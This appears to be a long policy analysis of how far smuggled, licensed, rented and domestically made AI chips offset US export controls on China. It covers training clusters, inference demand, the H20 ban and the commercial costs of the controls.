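The smuggled chips arrived over two years, in several chip models, for many buyers, but even the low total would be enough for one Colossus if a single owner had them all. The two largest alleged cases are more worrying because each involves a large quantity from one channel. But one supplier can serve many customers, and neither case shows that the chips ended up in one place.

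Bloomberg reported plans to install 115,000 chips in dozens of data centres in western China. An equal split among 36 sites would give each about 3,200, but if most of the chips went to one compound, it could be about half the size of Colossus. How the operators divide the chips therefore matters more than the total. The plans also don't show that the operators have obtained the chips.

To pool chips, a company has to own them or persuade their owners to cooperate. It also needs a building with enough power and cooling, and switches and cables fast enough to keep the chips busy. FDD notes that the US rules restrict these fast links as well as the chips. The chips should also be similar. In ordinary training, each chip processes a share of the data and waits for the others to finish before the next step, so an A100 in a cluster of H100s slows the others down unless engineers give it less work.

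China already has many AI chips that nobody has managed to pool. Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of the country's AI chips may be idle. He suggests that state-owned companies bought some of them for political reasons and ran the data centres badly. The 80% figure is uncertain, but a national total that includes such chips is a poor guide to how many DeepSeek or Moonshot can use.

However, Chinese labs may not need a cluster nearly as large as Colossus to keep their present position. DePue estimated that training V4 Pro took about 3,000 Blackwells and Kimi K3 about 4,500, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian report on his study. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* adds that each run would have lasted two or three months. If each Blackwell is equivalent to about two and a half H100s,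 those clusters would equal about 7,500 and 11,000 H100s, or 4% and 6% of Colossus. The servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme would be enough for a dozen clusters of the larger size.

These estimates depend on guesses about the training data and how efficiently the labs used their chips. DePue and his colleagues said they were not confident in the estimates, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). The estimates also cover only the final training runs, and a lab needs more chips for earlier experiments. But the estimate for Kimi K3 would have to be too low by a factor of nearly twenty for the model to have needed a cluster as large as Colossus.

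### How far distributed training gets round the limit

Distributed training spreads one run over several sites, which could let a company combine clusters that are too small on their own. The main obstacle is the time it takes to send data between sites. Suppose two sites train copies of a model with a trillion parameters and exchange updates of two bytes per parameter. Each update is 2,000 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If each training step takes ten seconds, exchanging updates after every step leaves the chips idle most of the time. If the sites work separately for 500 steps between exchanges, communication adds only about 3% to the length of the run.

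The saving has a drawback, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and the model may learn less from the same amount of computation. Each site in this arrangement also has to hold a whole copy of the model, along with the extra numbers that training requires. With a common method, that takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 gigabytes for a trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of 200 H100s. A university with one smuggled server of eight chips couldn't serve as a site of its own, but a data centre with 3,000 chips could.

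Distributed training therefore makes cluster size less of a limit, but it doesn't add any compute. Barnett likewise notes that a model trained across small clusters would still need a large amount of compute overall. If a Chinese company had ten sites of 3,000 chips, better networking might make them nearly as useful as one site of 30,000, but the company would still have far less compute than Colossus.

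The controls leak enough that they probably no longer stop Chinese labs from building clusters of a few thousand chips, which seem to be enough to train models several months behind the frontier. They look more effective against clusters of 100,000 chips or more inside China. Nobody has publicly identified one built from smuggled chips, and it would be difficult to hide. A copy of Colossus, with 200,000 chips, would draw about 300 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. Its power lines and cooling plant should be visible in satellite images, although the images wouldn't show whose chips were inside. American companies have also built larger clusters since March 2025, so a Chinese lab that assembled 200,000 smuggled H100s would still have a smaller cluster than the largest American ones.

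## Whether leaky controls limit how widely AI can be run

A lab trains a model once, but it needs chips to run the model for as long as anyone uses it, and more use takes more chips. This second need can quickly overtake the first. Srivathsun's *DeepSeek Open Infra* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. By February 2025, answering questions with V3 and its sister model R1 took an average of about 1,800 H800s, according to company figures reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Those chips processed 776 billion tokens a day. Companies measure use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Sixteen months later, ByteDance's model Doubao alone was handling more than 180 trillion a day, about 230 times as many, according to The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026).

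In general,

chips needed = (users × tokens per user per day) / (tokens per chip per day)

If twice as many people use a model, or each of them uses it twice as much, the operator needs twice as many chips. The number of chips needed to train the model doesn't depend on how much people use it. A few thousand smuggled chips can therefore be enough to train a good model but far too few to offer it to a whole country. If the 2,048 chips used to train DeepSeek's V3 were switched to serving it at the rate DeepSeek achieved, they would handle less than 0.2% of the tokens China was using each day by mid-2026.

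### How much of China's demand smuggled chips could serve

The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, published detailed speeds for V3 in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). They used 96 H100s in servers of eight. A server could read 52,300 tokens of input a second or write 22,300 tokens of output. Reading is faster because a chip can process a whole prompt at once, whereas it has to write an answer one token at a time. The two jobs ran on separate servers, so adding the speeds together would double-count the hardware. If users send r tokens of input for every token of output, the average per server is

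tokens per second = (r + 1) / (r / 52,300 + 1 / 22,300)

DeepSeek's users sent about 3.6 tokens for each one they received. At that ratio, a server handles about 40,000 tokens a second, or roughly 440 million a day per chip. DeepSeek's real service handled about 430 million a day per H800. The close match is partly luck, because DeepSeek saved work on 56% of its input by reusing stored results, while the SGLang test ran at full load with no quiet hours.

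Other measurements are much lower. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a peak of 1,376 tokens a second per chip, or about 119 million a day, for longer prompts. If each user must receive 50 tokens a second, the chip's total output falls to 74 tokens a second, or 6.4 million a day. A chip normally serves many users at once, so each time it loads the model's parameters from memory, it can use them for all of those users. To guarantee each user a fast reply, it must serve fewer users at a time, which lowers its total output.

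The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, estimated that China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). The table compares this total with what different numbers of chips could process if they only served a model like V3. The last row uses Epoch AI's central estimate of all chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

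| H100-class chips | At DeepSeek's own rate | At SemiAnalysis' peak rate | With fast replies for every user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.3 trillion (0.9%) | 1.2 trillion (0.2%) | 0.06 trillion (0.01%) |
| 100,000 | 43 trillion (9%) | 12 trillion (2%) | 0.6 trillion (0.1%) |
| 660,000 | 284 trillion (57%) | 78 trillion (16%) | 4 trillion (0.8%) |

Most known smuggling cases involve fewer than 10,000 chips, and even 10,000 would make almost no difference to national use at any of these rates. All the smuggled chips together might matter a great deal or very little, depending on how operators run them.

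The total for China is also uncertain. Another government institute, CCID, counted just over 175 trillion tokens a day for the same month, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至 6 月日均词元调用量超 175 万亿* (2026). At that volume, 660,000 chips running at DeepSeek's rate could serve the entire market. But ByteDance's figure for Doubao alone is higher than CCID's for the whole country, so CCID was probably counting something narrower. Many tokens also come from models that need less computing power per token than V3, and smuggled chips could serve a larger share of that traffic than the table suggests.

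Smuggled Blackwells could raise the share too. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* puts the H200 at 982 tokens a second with fast replies, thirteen times the H100's rate, although both chips count as one H100-equivalent. Better software may explain some of the difference, but the H200 also has more memory for users' conversations. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* puts the B300 at 1,779 tokens a second with fast replies and 15,868 at its peak. Epoch estimates that about 140,000 of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. If they all performed like B300s, they could process 22 trillion to 192 trillion tokens a day, or 4% to 38% of CAICT's total.

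### Signs of a shortage

If the controls limit inference, Chinese companies should be turning customers away, slowing their services or charging more. There are signs of all three, though not all of them point to the controls as the cause.

In his AI Frontiers essay, Chris Miller thought the controls might have done more to limit deployment than to slow the development of Chinese models. He noted that DeepSeek restricted access to its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, after releasing R1, and he presumed that it lacked the chips to meet demand. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, also suggested that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by making inference scarcer or more expensive.

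DeepSeek was more explicit when it launched V4 in April 2026. It blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for charging up to twelve times as much for V4 Pro as for the smaller V4 Flash, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected to struggle to serve V4 quickly enough until the second half of the year, when Huawei was due to ship new machines in quantity. But about a month after the launch, before those machines were due, DeepSeek made a 75% cut in V4 Pro's price permanent. A company that can't serve its existing customers has little reason to attract more, so either DeepSeek had found more capacity than it expected, or it was willing to let the service slow down rather than lose customers to competitors.

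Most of its competitors were raising prices. In March, Tencent's cloud business raised the price of its core models by more than 430%, and Alibaba's cloud business announced increases of 5% to 34% for some AI computing, according to The Business Times. Zhipu's API prices rose 83% in the first quarter, yet use of its models more than quadrupled. In June, ByteDance charged twice as much for a new version of Doubao as for the old one. Cui Tingting of the market research firm IDC attributed the cloud companies' increases to supply shortages. According to CafeF's *Cú sốc 2026* (2026), developers also complained that Chinese cloud services were capping and slowing their requests.

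But OpenAI and Anthropic also raised prices and limited how much customers could use their models, Fortune (2026) reported, and Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses raised prices before the Chinese ones did, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国のクラウド大手がAI利用料を相次ぎ値上げ･有料化､需要急増に加え半導体高騰も響く* (2026). Demand had jumped everywhere, and memory chips had become much more expensive. Chen's *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization as LLM providers reportedly signal price* (2026) describes the Chinese increases as an attempt to earn a return after years of price cutting. Higher prices therefore show that compute was scarce relative to demand, but not how much of the scarcity came from export controls.

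Comparisons of Chinese and foreign AI services give mixed evidence of a chip shortage. CAICT found that Chinese models wrote an average of 78 tokens a second in August 2026, while typical foreign ones wrote 113, according to IT之家's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿，是 2025 年 12 月的近 4 倍* (2026). Replies would be slower if operators were trying to serve as many users as possible with each chip. But Chinese services started replying sooner, after 1.3 seconds compared with 2.1, and charged about a ninth as much. The models also differ in size and quality, and the companies have different profit margins, so none of these gaps directly measures a shortage of chips.

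Tencent's spending is better evidence. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) finds that the company's investment drifted down in 2025 because it struggled to get AI chips. Weak demand is unlikely to explain the decline, since Tencent had enough customers and reason to invest. Alibaba, which designs its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad, was less affected. Rhodium also finds that lack of finance limits Chinese companies, and that the chip shortage eased in 2026, partly because licensed H200s began to arrive in August. That relief may not last, since Nvidia had stopped selling these chips by November.

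### Idle chips and other reasons for doubt

The claim that up to 80% of China's AI chips sit idle seems to contradict all this. If it were true and the idle chips were usable, China could double its inference by raising the share in use from 20% to 40%, without smuggling any chips. An official total suggests that some chips may be idle. China had 2.45 million petaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of July 2026, according to IT之家's *全国日均Token词元调用量较两年前实现千倍级增长* (2026). If the total refers to 16-bit operations, as seems likely, it equals about 2.5 million H100s (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). Processing 500 trillion tokens a day at DeepSeek's rate would take fewer than 1.2 million H100s.

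But the chips in a national total are not all interchangeable. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, said in November 2026 that computing power was in surplus and in shortage at the same time, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Some customers need large clusters for training, while others need only small groups of chips for inference. Demand also varies by hour. Places with cheap electricity often have few customers, and the places with customers are short of electricity.

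Daily swings in demand alone can leave many chips idle. If demand at the busiest hour is twice the daily average, an operator with just enough chips for that hour will leave half its capacity unused over the day, yet have none to spare at the peak. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that some Chinese labs introduced peak and off-peak prices in 2026. This is a sensible response to the problem, but would make little sense if chips were plentiful all day.

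Poor management makes some chips unusable at any hour. Miller noted that many medium-sized Chinese data centres seemed to lack the stability to serve AI models at scale. He also suggested that the controls may have prompted some of the politically motivated buying by state-owned companies, though he called the evidence weak. If so, the controls would have encouraged companies that couldn't use chips well to buy chips that would otherwise have gone to more capable companies.

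The 80% figure dates from before demand surged in 2026, and higher prices should have brought some idle chips into use since then. Chips that stay idle when prices have doubled are probably old, badly connected or in the wrong place. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business told the same conference that demand for compute was growing three times as fast as supply. He sells computing services, so he benefits if customers believe that, but his claim is hard to reconcile with a large reserve of good chips. Idle capacity makes the official totals misleading, but it doesn't show that the leading companies have enough compute.

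Inference on Chinese chips is a more serious challenge to the controls. Serving a model demands less of the links between chips than training one does, so weaker hardware is easier to use. Kumar and Sahu (2026), in *From Chips to LLMs*, write that DeepSeek worked with Huawei before V4's launch to make the model run on Huawei's Ascend 950, and that eight Chinese chipmakers had adapted V4 to their products on the day of release. The inference version of the Ascend 950 outperforms Nvidia's H20 but not the H200, according to Reuters reporting cited in domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*.

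This also makes smuggled chips more valuable. If Huawei's chips can run models for users, a lab can reserve its Nvidia chips for training, where Chinese alternatives are weaker. The table above shows what smuggled chips could do if they ran models for users, but they may contribute more by doing work that domestic chips do badly.

Still, domestic chips help only if companies can buy enough of them, and DeepSeek's trouble in spring 2026 came partly from waiting for Huawei chips. Kumar and Sahu think limited chip production and slow links between chips restrict how widely China can deploy models like V4. To that extent, the controls on chipmaking equipment limit Chinese inference even when the controls on finished chips leak.

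More efficient models need fewer chips for each token, but so far they haven't made chips less scarce in China. According to DeepSeek's launch announcement, V4 Pro needs about 27% as many operations per token as the earlier V3.2 when it works with a million tokens of text, which would let the same processors do 3.7 times as much. The saving is probably smaller for short conversations. Meanwhile, the average exchange with a model grew from about 10,000 tokens to more than 50,000 in 2026, according to Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI. The Business Times, which reported his figures, links the rising demand to coding tools and AI agents. That fivefold increase would more than cancel DeepSeek's saving.

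### What limiting inference would limit

Export controls are least likely to limit military use. At DeepSeek's rate, 1,000 chips can process 430 billion tokens a day, enough for 8.6 million exchanges of 50,000 tokens each. An organisation with 100,000 analysts could give each of them 86 exchanges a day. China's government could also give military users priority, so that any national shortage fell on ordinary customers. Tasks that grow with the amount of data collected, such as having a large model watch millions of cameras continuously, could need far more chips. But for planning, translation or intelligence analysis, a limit on national inference would hardly restrict the army unless it also kept the army from getting its first thousand chips.

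The wider economy is more exposed because its demand comes from so many people. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, according to Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). If each of them made one more 50,000-token exchange, operators would need about 81,000 more H100-class chips, at DeepSeek's rate, to process the extra 35 trillion tokens a day. Of the known smuggling channels, only the two largest alleged ones could each supply that many on its own.

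Even so, losing a third of the country's inference would cost the economy less than a third of what it gains from AI, because customers give up the uses they value least when prices rise. Many commercial uses also need little compute. According to the same report, more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers already use AI for jobs such as checking products and maintaining equipment. A small specialised model can often do these jobs. Miller thought China would do comparatively well if the economic gains came from such tools rather than from the most capable models. The controls should hurt China more if the gains come from agents that work through long tasks for millions of employees.

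Chinese models can be popular with foreign customers even if China is short of compute, because they don't all have to run on Chinese hardware. In the last full week of November 2026, developers on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, used the leading Chinese models 11.9 times as much as the leading American ones, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). Anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models, so some of that traffic may have gone to chips in American data centres.

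AI-assisted research falls between military use and economy-wide use in the number of chips it needs. A single lab could run many research agents on relatively few chips. At the speed SemiAnalysis gives for fast replies, with eight tokens of input for each token of output, an H200 can keep about two agents writing at 50 tokens a second. Ten thousand H200s could therefore run more than 20,000 agents continuously, while the same number of H100s could run only about 1,600. Agents that reread long documents or large programs would need more chips. A limit on a country's total inference wouldn't stop a lab from running agents on this scale if it put research ahead of paying customers.

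But agents that do AI research also need chips for their experiments, because testing a new training method means training a model with it. If a lab uses all its chips to run agents, it has none left to test their ideas, and adding agents brings diminishing returns if they are all waiting for the same experimental cluster. A shortage of compute would therefore slow AI research more than it slows fields where agents mostly read, write and calculate. It would also force labs like DeepSeek to choose between serving their users and improving their next model.

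## Other sources of compute, and what the controls cost the United States

Smuggled chips matter most to Chinese companies that can't get compute any other way. Many can buy licensed chips, rent computing time abroad, or use chips from Huawei and its Chinese competitors. The table compares Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling with estimates for these alternatives.

| Source | H100e | What the figure covers |
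|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | Everything smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| Earlier lawful purchases | 460,000 | Foreign chips bought before the H200 licences |
| New licences | about 880,000 | Approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, few of them known to have led to deliveries |
| Rented abroad | about 1.2 million | Large clusters in use in November 2026 |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | Expected output in 2026 |

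Adding up the rows would be misleading, because some measure a stock built up over years, while others measure a few months of approvals or one year's output.

### Licensed chips that hardly arrived

Companies asked for permission to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X. The approvals exceed Epoch's central estimate of all smuggling by a third. Shipping all 3.4 million would have more than doubled China's compute, which ChinaTalk put at about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026, including rented chips.

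Applications probably overstate demand, since a company that expects BIS to cut its request has reason to ask for more than it wants. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists many approvals for exactly 75,000 chips, which looks like a ceiling on each supplier's sales to one customer. Still, the requests suggest that Chinese companies would have bought far more chips than smugglers were bringing them.

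Few of the approved chips are known to have arrived. Reuters reported in May that none had, according to Outlook India. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Legis1, which covers Congress, calls his testimony the first official confirmation that any H200s had gone to China. Rhodium Group dated the first arrivals to August. The committee's records still list the orders as "not shipped", and by November Nvidia had stopped supplying the chips.

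Most of the foreign chips that China bought lawfully therefore date from before April 2025. ChinaTalk counts about 460,000 H100 equivalents, nearly half from H20s and a quarter from H800s. It considers this its most reliable category because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

The US government's own licences could also have undermined the aim of keeping chips from China's military, even if no smuggler had succeeded. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as companies with alleged military backing. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks.

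### Beijing's restrictions on buying

Washington was only partly responsible for the lack of deliveries, since Beijing also discouraged purchases. Accounts of what Beijing did range from informal advice to an order, but they mostly describe different stages. In August 2025, soon after Washington reopened H20 sales, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the chip, particularly in government and security projects. They reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to pause purchases during a security review (Tomás, *China aims to triple AI chip output*, 2025). State-owned computing hubs had to get more than half their chips from Chinese manufacturers. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and by August 2026 it had ordered technology companies to find alternatives to Nvidia's best products (The Business Times, *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*, 2026).

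These measures restricted open purchases, but Chinese companies still seem to want foreign chips. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey in June 2026, Chinese technology executives said 30% of their spending on AI chips went to Chinese products. They expected that share to reach 46% within a year, which would still leave more than half for foreign chips. Beijing also seems to have done little to restrict renting chips abroad or the domestic grey market.

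It is therefore wrong to count all of Nvidia's lost trade since August 2025 as a success or a cost of the US controls. No one can know how much of that trade Beijing would have blocked without them, because its own restrictions may have been a response to three years of American ones.

### Computing rented in South-East Asia

Renting has probably given Chinese companies more compute than smuggling has. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips accounted for about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. It puts the share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100e, among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models.

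The Institute for Progress expected a similar share, 24% by the end of 2026, with three-quarters of the data centres in South-East Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the institute's estimate as about 1 million H100e out of 4.6 million. But the institute says this capacity is hard to measure, because cloud companies rarely reveal who their customers are or how much each one uses.

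The totals are less certain than the similar shares make them seem. In April, ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third, and a third of its total then would have been about 0.9 million H100e. Its estimate of rented compute has risen since, but the share has fallen because its estimate of China's total compute has risen much more. If 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of the total, China has about 6 million, over twice the April estimate.

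Growth at particular sites is better documented. ChinaTalk used Epoch's data to count about 0.7 million H100e added between January and October 2026 at sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. That is slightly more than Epoch's central estimate of the compute smuggled into China in two years. ByteDance's planned capacity in Johor is expected to reach 960 megawatts by 2027, according to ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would power 640,000 chips.

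The richest companies have depended on these sites to train models as well as to serve users. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips accessed remotely in South-East Asia. The report suggests that Chinese companies preferred third countries to the United States because Washington has more power to collect intelligence at home. Stopping every smuggler would not have removed these two companies' main source of advanced chips.

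That may change now that large-scale rental requires a licence. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of its frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop over half of the rented compute to gain the six months in the article's title. One obstacle is the exemption for recommendation systems. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, which runs both recommendation systems and chatbots. BIS would have to find out which of the two the chips are being used for.

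Some labs could suffer badly if BIS enforces the rule strictly. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the time between its major releases might grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. BIS has also blocked an alternative to renting. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly as much compute as China's whole rented pool, but BIS returned the applications without action.

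Closing one channel makes the others more valuable. After the H20 ban in April 2025, Chinese companies trained more of their models offshore, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that in November 2026, when Chinese companies expected limits on renting, they hurried to reserve capacity abroad. At the same time, traders in China stockpiled restricted chips because buyers feared a crackdown on smuggling. Smuggling will therefore likely matter more if the rental rule works than it did while renting was easy.

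### What Chinese factories can make

In a separate report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that the company made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips amount to about 880,000 H100e. That is less than 4% of the compute in the chips that Nvidia will ship that year, but nearly twice the compute that smugglers brought into China in 2025, by Epoch's central estimate. Huawei's software is less mature, however, so its chips deliver less of their rated speed in practice.

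US controls restrict China's ability to make both the processors and the memory for AI chips. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. As a result, Huawei's best current chip has about half the processing speed of an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

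SMIC can still make many of these weaker processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei, it could produce tens of millions of processors a year, but memory limits the number of finished chips.

Epoch's breakdown for 2026 shows how Huawei copes with the memory shortage. Half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. About 240,000 use faster, Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The remaining 510,000, a third of the total, depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

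China's "domestic" production includes a good deal of leakage. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei obtained roughly two million of the processors from TSMC through front companies, because of a single failure to check who was ordering. Each 910C contains two processors, so that would be enough for a million chips if all the processors worked and Huawei had enough memory. Epoch's totals imply that each 910C equals about 0.8 H100e, so the million chips would come to as much as 800,000 H100e, which is more than Epoch's central estimate for all the smuggled Nvidia chips.

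The November rule also tightened checks on foreign chip factories that serve Chinese designers. TSMC and Samsung have since begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, among others, according to Financial Times reporting cited by ChinaTalk.

Other Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly, though their revenue is a poor measure of how much compute they supply. Moore Threads expected its revenue for the first half of 2026 to rise by as much as 149%, and analysts expected Iluvatar's sales to triple. Morgan Stanley estimates that China met 42% of its own demand for AI chips in 2025 and will meet 70% by the end of the decade. That share can rise because domestic output grows or because imports fall, so a higher share doesn't by itself mean that Chinese companies have enough chips.

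### The H20 ban as a test

The H20 ban is the closest thing to an experiment on whether smuggling replaces legal trade. Nvidia couldn't sell the chip to China from April to July 2025. The Financial Times found that dealers sold over $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in those three months or so. Epoch converts that to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Between the H20's launch in 2024 and the ban, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, about 1.5 million chips or 220,000 H100e.

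The comparison needs a common period. Spread over four or five quarters, the earlier imports come to the amounts in the middle column.

| Measure | Lawful H20s in an average quarter | Smuggled during the ban | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $3.6–4.5 billion | $1 billion | 22–28% |
| Processing speed | 44,000–55,000 H100e | 44,000 H100e | 80–100% |
| Memory | 300,000–370,000 H20s' worth | up to 48,000 H20s' worth | 13–16% |

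Smuggling replaced about a quarter of the spending but most of the processing speed, because smuggled chips provided more speed per dollar than H20s. An H20 cost about $12,000 and had roughly 15% of an H100's speed, so buyers paid around $80,000 for the equivalent of one H100 (an H100e). Smuggled chips cost about $42,000 each, but Epoch assumes that over half were B200s, each as fast as two and a half H100s, which brings the price down to about $23,000 per H100e.

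Smuggled chips could not make up for the loss of H20s for a company that wanted to serve users, because a B200 has only about twice an H20's memory and memory bandwidth. Even if every smuggled chip had been a B200, 24,000 of them would have replaced the memory of only about 48,000 H20s. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models. On this evidence, smuggling could offset most of the ban's effect on training but only a small part of its effect on inference.

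The test's result is uncertain for several other reasons. The $1 billion covers only sales that reporters could document, so the real replacement may have been larger. But it is measured at resale prices, while the $18 billion is what Nvidia charged. If resellers charged 50% above list price, the smuggled chips would have cost about $670 million at list price, or 15% to 19% of an average quarter's H20 sales. Buyers who expected the ban may also have stocked up on H20s beforehand, which would inflate the pre-ban quarterly average and reduce the need for replacements during the ban.

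The most serious problem is that smuggling began before the ban. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers brought in about 159,000 H100e in 2024, or 40,000 a quarter. If they continued at that rate, very few of the 44,000 H100e documented during the ban would have replaced H20s. Measuring replacement requires knowing how much smuggling increased, and Epoch's 2025 figures aren't an independent measure of that because they rely partly on the same Financial Times report.

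There is some direct evidence that at least some buyers treated smuggled chips as a substitute for lawful ones. Epoch notes that demand for grey-market chips seemed to fall when the US government first said it would allow H20 sales again, though it is unclear whether demand recovered after China restricted imports.

### Lost sales and research money

Jensen Huang has called China a $50 billion market that is "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to The Korea Times. Losing that full amount would be the largest direct cost of the controls, but Nvidia's actual loss is smaller because it can sell scarce chips elsewhere and Beijing would have blocked some of the sales anyway.

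Nvidia also hasn't lost all its Chinese business. It recorded $12.4 billion of revenue in China in the six months to 26 July 2026, or 7% of its total revenue, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*. That is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that Nvidia is entirely out of China, unless most of the revenue came from products other than AI chips. Culper Research estimates that more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the previous financial year had a connection to China. Culper is a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, so it had an interest in finding a high figure.

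Leakage makes the controls less effective, but it also reduces what they cost Nvidia, since the company has already been paid for the chips that people smuggle or rent out. A critic who believes that nearly all the forbidden chips get through therefore can't also count the full $50 billion as lost.

Lost revenue could also mean less research, which would eventually weaken the American lead that the controls are supposed to protect. If a company spends a tenth of its revenue on research, losing $50 billion a year in sales would cut its research budget by $5 billion. But Nvidia's worldwide revenue in those six months was about $177 billion, so it is probably limited more by engineers and manufacturing capacity than by cash. The argument is stronger for a smaller supplier that depends on Chinese customers and can't easily replace them.

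Enforcement costs the government much less than these commercial losses. The administration asked Congress to increase BIS's budget by $215 million for 2027, less than half of one percent of Huang's $50 billion.

### Whether a leaky ban is the worst of both

The controls may hurt the United States most by helping Chinese chipmakers. Huang argues that shielding them from American competition strengthens them abroad, while selling to China would keep it dependent on US technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). If American chips leak into China anyway, the controls could fail to keep them out while still winning customers for Huawei and giving Beijing a reason to subsidise it.

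This argument is partly inconsistent. A smuggled or rented Nvidia chip competes with Huawei's just as a lawfully bought one does. If smugglers supplied everything that buyers wanted, few companies would buy Huawei's weaker chips and use its less mature software. More leakage therefore weakens both the controls' limits on China's computing power and the push towards domestic chips. The "worst of both" argument is stronger if Beijing is reacting to the threat of losing supply rather than to the shortage itself. A ban could then persuade Beijing to spend heavily on its own industry however many chips got through.

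Beijing's policy supports that reading but also suggests that Beijing would have spent the money anyway. The government set up its chip fund in 2014, and RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) describes state support for everything from chips to applications, some of it wasteful. Stewart Baker, a former official at the National Security Agency, called it "a delusion" to think H200 sales could keep China dependent. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing discouraged companies from buying. The Morningstar analyst Phelix Lee thinks Huang's talk of keeping China on American technology alerted Beijing to the danger of relying on it.

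That episode is good evidence that relaxing the controls now wouldn't restore China's dependence. It is weaker evidence that the controls never mattered, since by 2025 Beijing had seen Washington cut off one chip after another. The controls probably did speed up a policy China already had. They gave Chinese chipmakers revenue and technical feedback from large customers they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia.

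How much these chipmakers can do with the money depends on the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei's production will fall well short of Chinese demand even at its peak, so American sales would add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei's. As long as Huawei can't meet demand, a company that buys an Nvidia H200 doesn't leave a Huawei Ascend chip unsold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion about supply. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, and found that their total computing power would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

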